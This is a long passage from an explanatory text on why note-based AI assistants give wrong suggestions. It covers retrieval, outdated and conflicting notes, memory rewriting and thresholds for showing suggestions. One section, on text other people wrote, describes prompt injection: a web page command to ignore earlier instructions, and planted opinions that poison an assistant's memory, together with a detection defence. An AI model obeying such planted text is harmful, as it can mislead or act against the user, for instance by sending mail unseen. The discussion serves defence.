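A study of chest X-rays shows how retrieval can help and harm through the same mechanism. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5, a general model that accepts images, write reports on 100 X-ray studies under three conditions: with the image alone, with the image and three reports from similar X-rays of other patients, and with the image and three deliberately mismatched reports. The researchers compared the findings in each generated report with those in the original report using clinical F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a report adds findings or leaves them out.

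| Condition | Clinical F1 | Reports with an unsupported finding from the retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.201 | 0% |
| With relevant reports | 0.402 | 76% |
| With mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% |

The last column counts a finding as a hallucination only if it appears in both the generated report and a retrieved one, but not in the patient's original report. To estimate how much of this overlap could occur by chance, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only reports with the retrieved texts, which the model had never received, and found such an overlap in 18% of cases. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the 76% and 98%.

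The model copied text from the retrieved reports into 95% of its outputs when those reports were relevant and into all of them when they were mismatched, counting as copied any run of at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the original. It copied the position of one patient's catheter and another patient's missing breast into reports about other people. Copying also explains why the score doubled with relevant reports, since some of the copied findings happened to be correct.

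The similarity score was not a useful predictor of copied errors. The researchers sorted the cases into four groups by how similar the best match was, and the rates of copied errors, from the least similar group to the most, were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. X-rays resemble each other because they show the same anatomy, whether or not the patient is ill. For 24 of 28 X-rays with no listed disease, the system retrieved at least one report that described a disease.

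These percentages don't carry over to notes. The study was small, and LLaVA-1.5 is an old model with no special training in radiology. The task was also different. The retrieved reports were always about other patients, so the model should never have copied a specific detail from them, whereas the assistant replying to Ana should copy 6,500 from the June note.

The comparison with the X-rays is closer when an assistant uses old emails as models for a new one. If the user is inviting a speaker, last year's invitation to a different speaker is a good guide to tone and structure, but its date, fee and hotel are wrong for the new one. The assistant is especially likely to copy from a very similar email, but a high similarity score doesn't show that the details apply.

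A better filter would check whether the record concerns the same case. In a simulation, the researchers kept only reports whose diagnoses overlapped with the patient's. This removed 61% of the unsupported findings without losing any useful ones, but it required knowing the patient's true diagnoses, which the report was supposed to establish. The check is easier in a notes program, because the stored fields often identify the person, project and year.

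### The passage is there and the model misreads it

In the remaining errors, the context contains the right information but the model still gets the answer wrong. Itai and colleagues describe a question about the prices of three meeting-room systems. One system's price list had notes that changed its price, but models gave the basic fee, as they had for the other two. The June minutes could cause the same mistake if a line below "We agreed on 6,500" adds "including the 500 from last year".

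When the chunks of a long table were in random order, nearly all the models failed to extract the right entry, even though each chunk repeated the column headings. They often abstained instead of giving a wrong answer. This is another reason to keep chunks from the same note in their original order.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, looked for signs of such errors inside the model. They used circuit tracing, which estimates how strongly each part of the computation contributes to a later part, to build a graph for each answer. The points represent tokens at successive layers of the model, and the connections represent the estimated contributions between them.

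One study compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers by Llama-3 8B on each of three sets of questions that require combining passages. The graphs of correct answers had longer chains and more connections, while a few points tended to dominate the graphs of wrong answers. This is only a correlation, and harder questions could produce both the different graphs and the errors.

In a second test, each of 667 questions came with supporting passages and distractors. When the model answered wrongly, the question's tokens had less influence on each other in the early layers, and more of their influence went directly to answer words taken from the passages. The researchers interpret this as the model matching the passages to the surface of the question before it had processed what the question meant. A model that matches "workshop" and "budget" but misses "this year" could copy 5,200 in this way.

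They tested this by changing the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In the early layers, they increased attention among the question's tokens by half and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. That supports their interpretation, but they made all three changes together, so it isn't clear which one helped, and most of the errors remained. Developers who reach a model through a provider can't adjust its attention, so the finding mainly helps them understand the errors.

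### Which step fails most often

To find out how common each kind of error is, Leung and colleagues traced wrong answers back to their source in a system with four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. They described 16 types of error and built a program that sorts wrong answers into these types. The system incorrectly answered 832 of 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. The researchers then replaced fixed-length chunks with chunks that end at sentence boundaries, passed more chunks to the model, and ran the test again.

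| Stage | Errors before | Errors after | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 | A chunk lacks the words that identify its subject |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 | A needed chunk is not among the results |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 | A needed chunk is found but ranked too low |
| Generation | 272 | 288 | The model misreads the passages |
| Total | 832 | 534 | |

Before the changes, about two thirds of the errors began before the model wrote anything. The most common chunking error cuts text off from its context, as when the figure in the June minutes loses its heading. In one example, a passage explained why "the country" has so many typhoons, and the search missed it because the passage didn't contain the word "Philippines".

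The changes raised the share of correct answers from 73.3% to 82.8%, but generation errors increased slightly, as the formula predicts. A better search gives the model sufficient context more often, and the model gets a certain share of those cases wrong. Generation errors rose from a third of all errors to over half, so further improvements to the search would have brought smaller returns.

Fabricated content accounted for only 34 of the original 832 errors, and Leung and colleagues conclude that hallucination may get disproportionate attention in such systems. However, their method assigns each error to the stage that caused it, so if the search misses a note and the model invents a figure, the error counts as a retrieval error. The low count therefore shows that models rarely fabricated when they had the information they needed, not how often a user would see an invented claim.

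The counts for the individual stages are also rough. People checked 377 of the errors by hand and agreed with the program about the stage in only 57.8% of cases. They attributed 161 errors to retrieval and 93 to generation, compared with the program's 127 and 122, so retrieval's share of the errors is even larger by the human count. The 16 types also exclude faults in the documents. If the user never recorded the June decision and the assistant correctly copies 4,000 from the March note, the error fits none of the types.

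### When an agent searches from its own mistake

In a fixed pipeline, a retrieval error affects one suggestion and goes no further. An agent that searches repeatedly can use a wrong conclusion as the starting point for its next search. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic retrieval, describe the process formally. At step t, the agent has a memory Mₜ, which at first contains only the user's question. A search adds the retrieved text oₜ, and a reasoning step adds the agent's conclusion cₜ:

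Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ} or Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {cₜ}

The agent uses everything in this memory to choose its next query and eventually to write its answer. The formula does not distinguish passages the user wrote from conclusions the agent drew.

Suppose the agent finds the March note first and concludes that the budget is 4,000 euros. To answer Ana's question about food, it then searches for "workshop catering 4,000 euros". This query favours the March note and any mail that quotes it. The June minutes, which contain neither "catering" nor "4,000", rank lower. The agent now has several passages that repeat the wrong figure, and may become more confident in it.

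If each step has a 5% chance of adding a false conclusion and nothing removes one, the chance that the memory contains at least one after five steps is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This calculation is pessimistic because a later search can also find the June note and correct the error. Whether repeated searching helps depends on whether it adds errors or corrects them more often.

Lee and colleagues gave reasoning models a set of tools, including a search tool, and compared them with the same models working alone. The agents did better than the models alone when the context was clean and worse when it contained distractors, even random ones. The researchers think this decline happens because agents rely too heavily on the output of their tools and carry guesses based on a distractor into later steps. They also observed agents repeatedly running searches based on the distractor and collecting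 more irrelevant text. When distractors were present, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy.

Those experiments put distractors directly into the prompt. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, the agents had to find their own documents, and an agent using keyword search did better than a single search. The danger of compounding is therefore not a reason to avoid agents altogether.

This is a reason to keep the agent's conclusions separate from its evidence. The program can store retrieved passages word for word and have the model write the final sentence from those passages alone, without the agent's intermediate notes. It can also repeat the search with Ana's original words before the model writes the answer. The June minutes might then appear, because the query would no longer include the figure of 4,000 euros that lowered their ranking.

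## Notes that are outdated, contradictory or wrong

Even if the search finds the right notes and the model copies them correctly, Ana can get the wrong budget, because a note may be out of date or may have been wrong from the start.

### When a newer note replaces an older one

Ana's question matches the March and June notes about equally well, because she is asking for the figure and so mentions neither 6,500 nor 4,000. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated version first, using 468 public facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team an athlete plays for. When the question asked for the current value, embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and BM25 did so 59% of the time.

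A program could instead look for contradictions whenever the user saves a note, and mark the older note as replaced. Similarity is also a poor way to detect contradictions. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared pairs of statements and found an average similarity of 0.81 when the second contradicted the first and 0.80 when it restated it. Changing a figure alters fewer words than rephrasing a sentence does. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, also tested 13 embedding models on invented financial texts and found that they generally struggled with numerical details, such as whether a market share grew by 2% or 20%.

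### Favouring recent notes

The program can use the stored dates to rank newer notes higher. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, combines similarity and age in one score:

score(q, c) = α · cos(q, c) + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age / h)

The recency part halves every h days (the half-life), and α sets the weight of similarity. Grofsky's defaults are 0.7 for α and 14 days for h. Suppose the March note has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and the June note 0.78. On 14 September, they are 189 and 88 days old.

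| Half-life | March note | June note |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| 90 days | 0.630 | 0.698 |

With a half-life of 14 days, both notes are so old that their ages hardly affect the ranking, and the March note stays ahead. With a half-life of 90 days, the June note ranks higher. Grofsky's results also depended on the settings. In a collection of 849,579 logon records, the score always put the newest relevant record in the top ten when the weight suited that collection, but never with the default weight.

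The 90-day setting works badly when an old note is still true. Suppose the user is ordering lunch for the workshop, and a note from two years ago records that Ana is allergic to nuts. That note has a similarity of 0.80 and scores 0.561. A note from last week about another lunch scores 0.634, even though its similarity is only 0.50. Ten such notes would push the allergy note out of the top ten.

Different kinds of facts should therefore lose weight at different rates. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives an example in which a cancer treatment has a "shelf life" of 98 days and a genetic test result has one of 3,847 days. The treatment's weight falls to 0.27 after 130 days, while the test result's weight is still 0.95 after 160 days. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best rate of decay ranged from zero for stable diagnoses to very steep for political events, and that simply preferring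 recent texts did harm. But learning these rates takes expert knowledge or labelled examples, and few people have either for their own notes. A cautious program could apply the recency score only to subjects that change often, such as budgets and deadlines.

Relying on the most recent statement also fails when an old one reappears. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested a memory system on 130 changes taken from software projects. The system treated the latest statement about a setting as current, and 98.5% of its answers were correct. When Yadav fed in the old statements again word for word, as if someone had reopened an old document, accuracy fell to 10.8%. Adding a rule against reinstating a replaced value brought it back to 97.7%. The system comes from Yadav's own company and a small model wrote the answers, but the failure follows from treating the latest statement as current.

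The repair can fail because old values sometimes do return. Suppose the index contains 4,000, then 6,500, then 4,000 again. The user may have forwarded the March email in July, or a sponsor may have withdrawn in July and the budget really dropped back to 4,000. Yadav points out that a rule that uses only the values and their order cannot be right in both cases. The original wording may distinguish them, since "the sponsor is out, so we're back to 4,000" describes a change and a forwarded email does not. This is a reason to give the model the notes themselves instead of a list of extracted values.

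### Putting the dates in the prompt

Ranking the current note first is not enough if the old one is also in the prompt. Murshed gave two models the top five results for each question, with and without the year of each statement. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Statements in the prompt | Qwen2.5-14B, no years | Qwen2.5-14B, with years | GLM-4.6, no years | GLM-4.6, with years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
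| Ranked by similarity | 55.8 | 95.9 | 61.1 | 95.7 |
| Newer of the top two moved to first place | 32.9 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 94.4 |
| Older versions deleted beforehand | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.0 |

When the statements had no years, moving the newer one to the top doubled the share of searches that ranked the current version first, but made Qwen's results 23 points worse. Reversing the order of the same statements produced a 14-point gain instead, so Qwen may have treated the last statement as the latest. When the statements included years, the order hardly mattered. Adding a date takes only a few tokens per note, which makes it the least demanding remedy for outdated notes, provided that the dates are right.

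Deleting the older versions worked slightly better in this test, but the program has to recognise that two statements are about the same fact. It did this by matching full names, and when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the proportion of searches that ranked the current version first fell from 97% to 17%. Personal notes are full of short forms, and a program that doesn't connect "the Lisbon thing" with the workshop would keep both budgets. Treating two different facts as the same is a worse mistake, because the program then deletes a note that is still valid.

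Dates help far less when the search has found only the old note. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gave models 50 pieces of official advice that had since been replaced, and asked the same question with a date before the change and a date after it. The date had only a modest effect on whether the models chose the old or the new answer. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47.

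For the March note, a line such as "Replaced on 18 June" should therefore work better than "Written on 9 March". The line doesn't include the new figure, but it gives the model a reason not to rely on the old one. The program or the user must first link the two notes, and a wrong link would mark a valid note as outdated.

### Which side the model takes

Some notes contradict each other without one clearly replacing the other, and a note can contradict what the model learned in training. Such conflicts seem to be common. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of unambiguous general-knowledge questions.

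Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, showed that one outdated statement can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. They gave two models four numbered statements, one of which contained the answer, and explained that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. When the other three statements were unrelated, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When one of those three was replaced with an older version of the fact, accuracy fell to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer gave the old value.

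Part of this effect may come from the models' training data. In one example, the newer statement gives Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the older one correctly gives Beaumarchais. A model that chooses the older statement may be repeating its training data. That data contains nothing about Ana's workshop, so the bias towards 4,000 euros could be weaker.

Larger models also have trouble with conflicting passages. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did best on both conflicts over time (68% correct) and conflicts with misinformation (61.5%). Most of the conflicts over time required several steps of reasoning, so a conflict between two dated budget notes should be easier to resolve. In summaries, the models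 tended to rely too much on the first passage. Qwen seemed to do the opposite in Murshed's test, so no single ordering of the notes is safe for every model.

The user may never learn that their notes conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting answers in texts of about 1,000 words, and the models almost always gave one without mentioning the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction.

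When a note contradicts what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the note. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models, most of them small, on multiple-choice questions in common sense and arithmetic. On average, models that had answered correctly on their own kept their answer only 31% of the time when a document asserted a wrong one, and 41% of the time when the user did. Models that had answered incorrectly accepted a correction from a document 90% of the time.

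Ahmed and colleagues got similar results with real but outdated medical advice. One old document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document in case of conflict, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, one old document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

An instruction such as "Use only facts from the notes below" probably has a similar effect. It keeps the model from inventing a budget, but it also makes the model less likely to correct a mistake in a note. If the user once wrote that Lisbon is an hour ahead of London, the assistant may propose a call to Ana at the wrong hour, even though the model learned in training that the two cities keep the same time.

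Whether the model should follow a note over what it learned in training depends on the task, as *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out. A note about Lisbon is the right source when the user asks what they wrote, but not when they are arranging a call. A workable rule is for the model to rely on notes for private matters, such as budgets and agreements, and to flag a note that contradicts public knowledge. The flags will sometimes be wrong, especially when the world has changed since the model's training ended.

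When two notes conflict, the safest remedy is to show the user both, with a question such as "4,000 euros (March) or 6,500 euros (June)?" The user can often answer at a glance, for instance because they remember the June meeting. But the question interrupts them, and a draft reply has room for only one figure, so it makes sense to show both only when the notes' dates and wording don't show which figure is right.

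### Mistakes, jokes and abandoned plans

Sometimes a note is wrong or outdated and no other note contradicts it. The user may have typed 5,600 instead of 6,500 in the minutes, or joked that the budget was "one million euros and a helicopter". They may also have dropped a plan to move the workshop to Porto in conversation, without writing it down. The plan would then still be the newest note on the subject, so a recency score would favour it.

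A language model lacks the background to the notes, so it can recognise an obvious joke but can't tell that a plausible figure is a typing error. Keeping the original wording at least preserves signs of doubt, such as "maybe" or a question mark, which a machine-written summary might drop. The user could also label notes as ideas, plans or decisions, but people who write hasty notes are unlikely to keep doing this for every note.

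The remaining option is to make errors easy to correct once the user notices them. This is a central aim of *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026), a memory assistant for people who forget things said in conversation. It records conversations with consent, transcribes them, and uses a language model to extract records of tasks, appointments, names and the places where people put things. Each answer links to the conversation it came from, and users can read, correct and delete the records.

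The system stores the transcript beside the extracted record because the record can be wrong. Jawaid and colleagues tested the transcription on recordings of people reading aloud. The error rate rose from 5.7% of words in clean recordings to 10.6% in the noisiest, and nearly all the errors were wrong words, not missing ones. A reader can see a gap in a transcript but has no sign that "fifty-five hundred" should be "sixty-five hundred". The researchers note that a citation can show that a stored record supports the answer, but not that the record matches what someone said.

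Deleting a record in REMORA also removes its embedding, its tags and the citations that point to it. An earlier design spread this data over three databases, and if deletion failed in one of them, the assistant could still retrieve the deleted memory. The researchers moved everything into a single database so that a deletion either succeeds completely or doesn't happen. Correcting a record creates a new version and keeps the old one, but searches include only one version of each record.

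It is still unknown whether all this leads to fewer wrong answers. The team surveyed 50 people and tried the assistant with ten who reported memory difficulties, but has not yet measured how well it retrieves, how faithful its answers are, or how reliably it abstains. The controls also depend on someone using them, and few people would read through thousands of records to find errors. Most corrections will probably start when the user happens to notice a wrong suggestion.

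### Text the assistant wrote

An assistant can also add errors to the notes, because the program indexes the mail the user sends, including any wrong suggestions left in it. In the invented example from the previous section, 12% of suggestions were wrong, so a user who accepts 100 suggestions and corrects half of the wrong ones adds six false statements to the index under their own name.

An assistant that writes "4,000 euros" in September creates a new copy of the March figure, dated after the June minutes. A program that treats the latest statement as current would then reinstate the old budget. The system tested in Yadav's second experiment made this kind of error when it received old statements again.

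Some assistants also keep their own memory of the user. According to *Supersede* (2026), the assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run background processes that rewrite this memory to keep it current. Murshed tested several similar tools on 150 of the changed facts. Qwen2.5-14B wrote all the answers, and the model in brackets decided how to rewrite the memory.

| How the program kept the memory | Correct answers |
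|---|---|
| All statements unchanged, without years | 57.3% |
| LangMem (GLM-4.6) | 61.3% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 (Qwen2.5-14B) | 62.7% |
| LangMem (Qwen2.5-14B) | 83.3% |
| ERASE, rebuilt by Murshed (Qwen2.5-14B) | 86.7% |
| ERASE, rebuilt by Murshed (GLM-4.6) | 98.0% |

Every tool did better than undated statements, but the results varied widely and the tools introduced new errors. With GLM-4.6, LangMem merged old and new values into short histories, from which Qwen often took the wrong value. When ERASE ran with Qwen, it deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention, and the search returned no version of 13% of the facts. The same answering model had scored 95.9% on the full set of 468 facts when given the unchanged statements with their years.

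An assistant's summary can also go out of date when the note behind it changes. Yadav reports that in 40 artificial cases involving program code, a small model never answered correctly when given only an outdated summary, but was right 97.5% of the time when given the current code instead. So if the user changes the June minutes, the program should discard any summary of them and return to the minutes themselves.

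The main remedy is to exclude text labelled as the assistant's from the evidence. But leaving out every sent email that the assistant drafted would lose information, because the user may have changed a figure before sending it, and that change may be the only record of a new decision. The program could compare the sent email with the draft and count only the user's changes as evidence. However, it would then ignore the user's confirmation when they check a correct suggestion and send it unchanged.

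### Text that other people wrote

Clipped web pages and received emails can contain one-sided or false claims, and sometimes text planted to influence the assistant. The venue might write in an email that the user has agreed to pay 7,000 euros, when the user has only asked for a quote. If the prompt includes the sender's name, the model can write "the venue's email gives 7,000 euros" instead of presenting the figure as agreed.

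Planted instructions are a different problem. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2027) explains that when a web page contains a command to ignore earlier instructions, a person reading it doesn't take it as addressed to them, but a language model may obey it. The possible damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. A user has a chance to notice something odd in a draft before sending it, but if the assistant can send mail by itself, the problem might not be noticed in time.

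Planted text can bias an assistant's answers without containing an instruction. In *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027), slanted opinions in an assistant's memory tilted its later answers on the same subject, including those of GPT-5.5. The proposed defence detected 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. If 2,000 of the user's 6,000 chunks came from other people and ten of those were planted, a filter with these rates, applied to the 2,000, would catch about eight planted chunks and also flag about 111 harmless ones. The user would have to review all the flagged chunks or risk losing real mail.

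A simpler precaution is to leave clipped web pages out of searches about the user's own affairs, since they are unlikely to contain the budget for Ana's workshop. These searches still have to include mail from other people, because it contains booking codes, quotes and Ana's own decisions.

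## Deciding when to show a suggestion

Some suggestions will be wrong even after careful searching and filtering, so the program needs a rule for when to withhold a suggestion. A suggestion that nobody asked for has to be both probably right and worth the interruption.

### A threshold from costs and benefits

Suppose a right suggestion saves the user b minutes, a wrong one costs c minutes, and every suggestion takes a minutes of attention. If the suggestion is right with probability p, showing it gains on average

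p · b − (1 − p) · c − a

minutes, while showing nothing gains zero. The program should therefore show it only if

p > (c + a) / (b + c)

Suppose looking up the workshop budget would take 2 minutes, a wrong figure wastes 10 minutes on average, and reading the suggestion takes 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. The threshold is then 10.1 / 12, or 84%.

The 10 minutes is an average. If the user catches 80% of wrong figures, spending 1 minute on each, and the other 20% reach Ana and take 46 minutes each to sort out, the average is 0.8 + 9.2 = 10 minutes. The value of c varies with the kind of suggestion. For a turn of phrase that the user can judge at a glance, c might be 1 minute, which lowers the threshold to 37%. For a figure in a contract, it might be an hour, which raises the threshold to 97%. A single threshold for all suggestions would either hide a lot of harmless wording or let through too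 many doubtful figures.

This is a simple case of a rule that Horvitz derived in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook. LookOut estimated from the text of an email how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes (acting or not acting, when the user does or doesn't want it) and set the threshold at the probability where acting and not acting have the same expected value. The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed opportunity matters more.

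LookOut could also ask the user first, for example "Is it 6,500 euros?" Suppose answering takes half a minute but makes the user check, so no wrong figure gets through. Asking then saves 1.5 minutes if the figure is right and loses 0.5 if it is wrong, for an average gain of 2p − 0.5 minutes. With the other assumptions unchanged, asking is better than showing nothing when p is above 25%, and showing the figure outright is better than asking only when p is above 96%. This range is so wide because we assumed that the user always notices a wrong figure, but someone who gets a question in every email will soon stop reading the questions carefully.

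*Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants, proposes that the choice should also depend on the source of the uncertainty, because a question only helps if the user can resolve it. If two notes disagree about the budget, it makes sense to ask, because the user may remember which is right. If no note mentions a deadline, it's better to show nothing, because a question would only hand the work back to the user. If it isn't clear what the user is about to write, the program can wait for a few more words.

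### Where the probability could come from

The threshold is useful only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 84% of the suggestions the program rates as 84% likely to be right are right. The program can get p from three obvious sources, but none is calibrated to begin with.

The retrieval score is the easiest signal to obtain. Rhodes and Maes compared their program's scores with people's ratings of its suggestions. The scores had a correlation of only 0.36 with relevance, accounting for 13% of the variation in relevance ratings, and no significant correlation with usefulness. Adjusting the scores for query length made them worse. Their program matched words, and newer methods may do better, but a close match can still be out of date, like the March note.

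The program can also prompt the language model for a confidence score. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes GUMBO, an assistant that works from screenshots of a user's computer. For each possible suggestion, the model generates a score for how likely the user is to find any value in it, and GUMBO interrupts only if interrupting has a higher expected utility than staying silent. This is the same kind of rule as above, but the model generates the score like any other text, so nothing guarantees that users will find value in 80% of the suggestions scored 0.8.

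Poor estimates can make a carefully derived threshold worse than a crude one. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, let an assistant offer help only if

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need · C_FN)

where p_accept is the probability that the user accepts the offer, p_need is the probability that they need help, and C_FA and C_FN are the costs of an unwanted offer and a missed one. With costs of 10 and 2, the threshold is 83% if the need is certain and 91% if it is only 50% likely. They tested this on 233 recorded or simulated stretches of coding, writing and daily life, and also ran thresholds alone on estimates of need that were not calibrated:

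| Threshold | Needed help that it offered | Offers that were unwanted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 92.4% | 28.2% | 80.7 |
| From the costs alone | 38.5% | 40.3% | 46.8 |
| From the costs and the estimated need | 72.4% | 31.7% | 70.3 |

F1 combines recall, the share of needed help that the assistant offered, with precision, the share of its offers that the user wanted, and is low if either is low. The fixed threshold did best on every measure. Fu and colleagues got better results still when their full system used a small model they had trained to estimate both probabilities. It offered 98.9% of the needed help, and 22.9% of its offers were unwanted. Language models supplied the labels for this test, though they agreed with people on 89.1% of a sample.

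Users may also accept a suggestion that is wrong. A user who has forgotten the June meeting may accept the suggested 4,000 euros, and a program that learns from accepted suggestions will count the error as a success.

A sufficiency check, like the one that Joren and colleagues tested, gives only a yes or no, but this can be enough to separate good suggestions from bad ones. Take the earlier invented example, in which 80 of 100 contexts are sufficient. The assistant writes 76 right suggestions and 4 wrong ones from these, and from the other 20 it writes 8 wrong ones and otherwise abstains. With the costs above, showing all 88 suggestions saves

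76 × 2 − 12 × 10 − 88 × 0.1 = 23 minutes

Overall, the suggestions are right 86% of the time, just above the threshold. But those from sufficient contexts are right 95% of the time, and those from insufficient contexts are never right. A perfect check for sufficient context would hide the 8 suggestions that lack it and raise the saving to 104 minutes. A check that is right 93% of the time for both kinds of context would still save about 91 minutes, if its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Neither check would detect that the March note is outdated.

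The most dependable way to estimate p is to count how often similar suggestions were right in the past. A developer could group suggestions by whether the check passed, whether the notes have dates and whether the notes contain conflicting figures, then calculate the share that were right in each group. If 47 of 50 suggestions in a group were right, the estimate is 94%, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 98%. Fifty checked suggestions are therefore barely enough to show that a group exceeds the threshold.

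### What people did with suggestions

The benefit b is as uncertain as p, because even a correct suggestion may not help the user. Rhodes and Maes tested this in two experiments with people.

In the first, 27 people from MIT wrote a newspaper-style article about housing there, a hotly debated subject on campus. Fourteen of them had a text editor and a page for searching 16,240 articles from the student newspaper. The other 13 also had the Remembrance Agent in their editor and Margin Notes, which adds links to related documents beside web pages. Both programs took their suggestions from the same articles. Rhodes and Maes excluded two people in the first group who had viewed unusually many articles.

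Participants who received suggestions viewed an average of 7.3 different articles, compared with 2.8 for those who did not. They opened 4.9 of these through the Remembrance Agent, 1.9 through the search page and 0.5 through Margin Notes. They did not search significantly less than the other group, so the suggestions mostly led to reading that would not have happened otherwise. More than three quarters of them ranked the Remembrance Agent as their favourite of the three tools. One said its results were less relevant than the search engine's, but that he or she would never bother to use the search engine.

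Raters who didn't know which group a writer belonged to found no significant difference between the groups' essays in the number of facts, the number of references to the newspaper, or overall quality. There were only 25 essays and they varied a lot, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement. It shows that people read more when reading takes less effort, but not that they write better.

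In the second experiment, nine researchers rated suggestions for papers they had written. Margin Notes chose the suggestions from 152,860 citations and abstracts. Rhodes and Maes turned off its relevance threshold and hid the scores. The researchers gave the 112 suggestions an average of 3.3 out of 5 for relevance to the paper and 2.7 for usefulness. They rated half of the suggestions 1 or 2 for usefulness.

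About 14% of the suggestions scored high on relevance but low on usefulness. The raters already knew all of these works and had written 68% of them. Rhodes and Maes proposed leaving out works that the paper already cites or that the user wrote, but noted that some raters found familiar works useful as reminders.

A personal index makes this problem much worse, because the user has written or received nearly everything in it. Excluding the user's own writing would remove both budget notes. A suggestion is worth showing only if it contains something the user has forgotten or can't reproduce exactly, such as a booking code or a budget agreed three months ago. The program can't observe what the user remembers, but it can hold back text from a note they edited an hour ago or from an earlier message in the same exchange.

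Suppose the user remembers the budget half the time. In those cases a right suggestion saves almost nothing, and a wrong one does little harm because the user will notice the error. This halves both b and c, but the threshold only rises from 84% to 85%. The average saving from a suggestion that is right 95% of the time falls from 1.3 minutes to 0.6, slightly more than half, because the suggestion still takes six seconds to read.

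### Predicting when help is welcome

A suggestion can be right and new to the user and still come at a bad time. If the user wants help at that moment with probability w, and ignores the suggestion otherwise, the gain becomes

w · (p · b − (1 − p) · c) − a

and the threshold rises to

p > (c + a/w) / (b + c)

If the user wants only one suggestion in ten, each wanted suggestion has to make up for ten interruptions, which is why a is divided by w. With the values above, the threshold is then 92%, and it reaches 100% if the user wants only one in twenty.

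*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) uses a benchmark called JARVIS-Bench to test how well models can predict such moments. Seventy people enrolled, and 42 qualified by logging 28 to 44 days of meals, work, exercise, shopping and other activities and answering 100 questions about their preferences. The logs contain about 440 events per person, but the researchers had language models write roughly half of them to fill gaps and to express the preferences indirectly.

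The test has four tasks. The largest, run on 54 models, is to predict a person's answers to the 100 four-option questions. The models averaged 34.8% without any information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. The best model reached 55.0% with the log. When the prompt also contained a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 70.0%.

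Another task is to infer a person's mood. The best model correctly classified 69.9% of 123 events as positive, negative or mixed, but always answering "positive" would have scored 63.4%. The third task tests whether events from one area of life help answer questions about another, by removing or keeping one area at a time. Removing leisure events lowered the accuracy of three GPT-5 models on leisure questions by 12.8 points on average, the largest such drop.

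The fourth task is closest to the decision about Ana's email. The model receives a person's history from earlier days and has to predict whether they would want help at certain moments, and why. The participants had labelled these moments themselves. Only 15 participants had suitable data, with 254 moments in total, and they wanted help in 111 of them.

These numbers give a simple baseline. A program that always answers "yes" finds all 111 moments, and 111/254 = 43.7% of its answers are right. Its F1 is

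2 × 0.437 × 1 / (0.437 + 1) = 0.61

The best model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reached an F1 of 0.705 on all moments pooled together when it received them as text. Its average F1 per person was only 0.451, so the pooled result depends heavily on people with many labelled moments. Four of the ten models did no better with text than always answering "yes". With photographs instead of text, six did worse than that baseline, and the best scored 0.658. The models' reasons matched the participants' reasons at most 39.6% of the time.

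Zhang and colleagues tested fewer and older models on this task than they used for the preference task. They included none from Anthropic, and the newest from OpenAI were in the GPT-5 family, so the results don't show what current models can do. The moments also come only from days when the participant had given a reason for wanting help at least once, which probably makes the share of "yes" labels much higher than an assistant would encounter in ordinary writing.

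### The right note at the right moment

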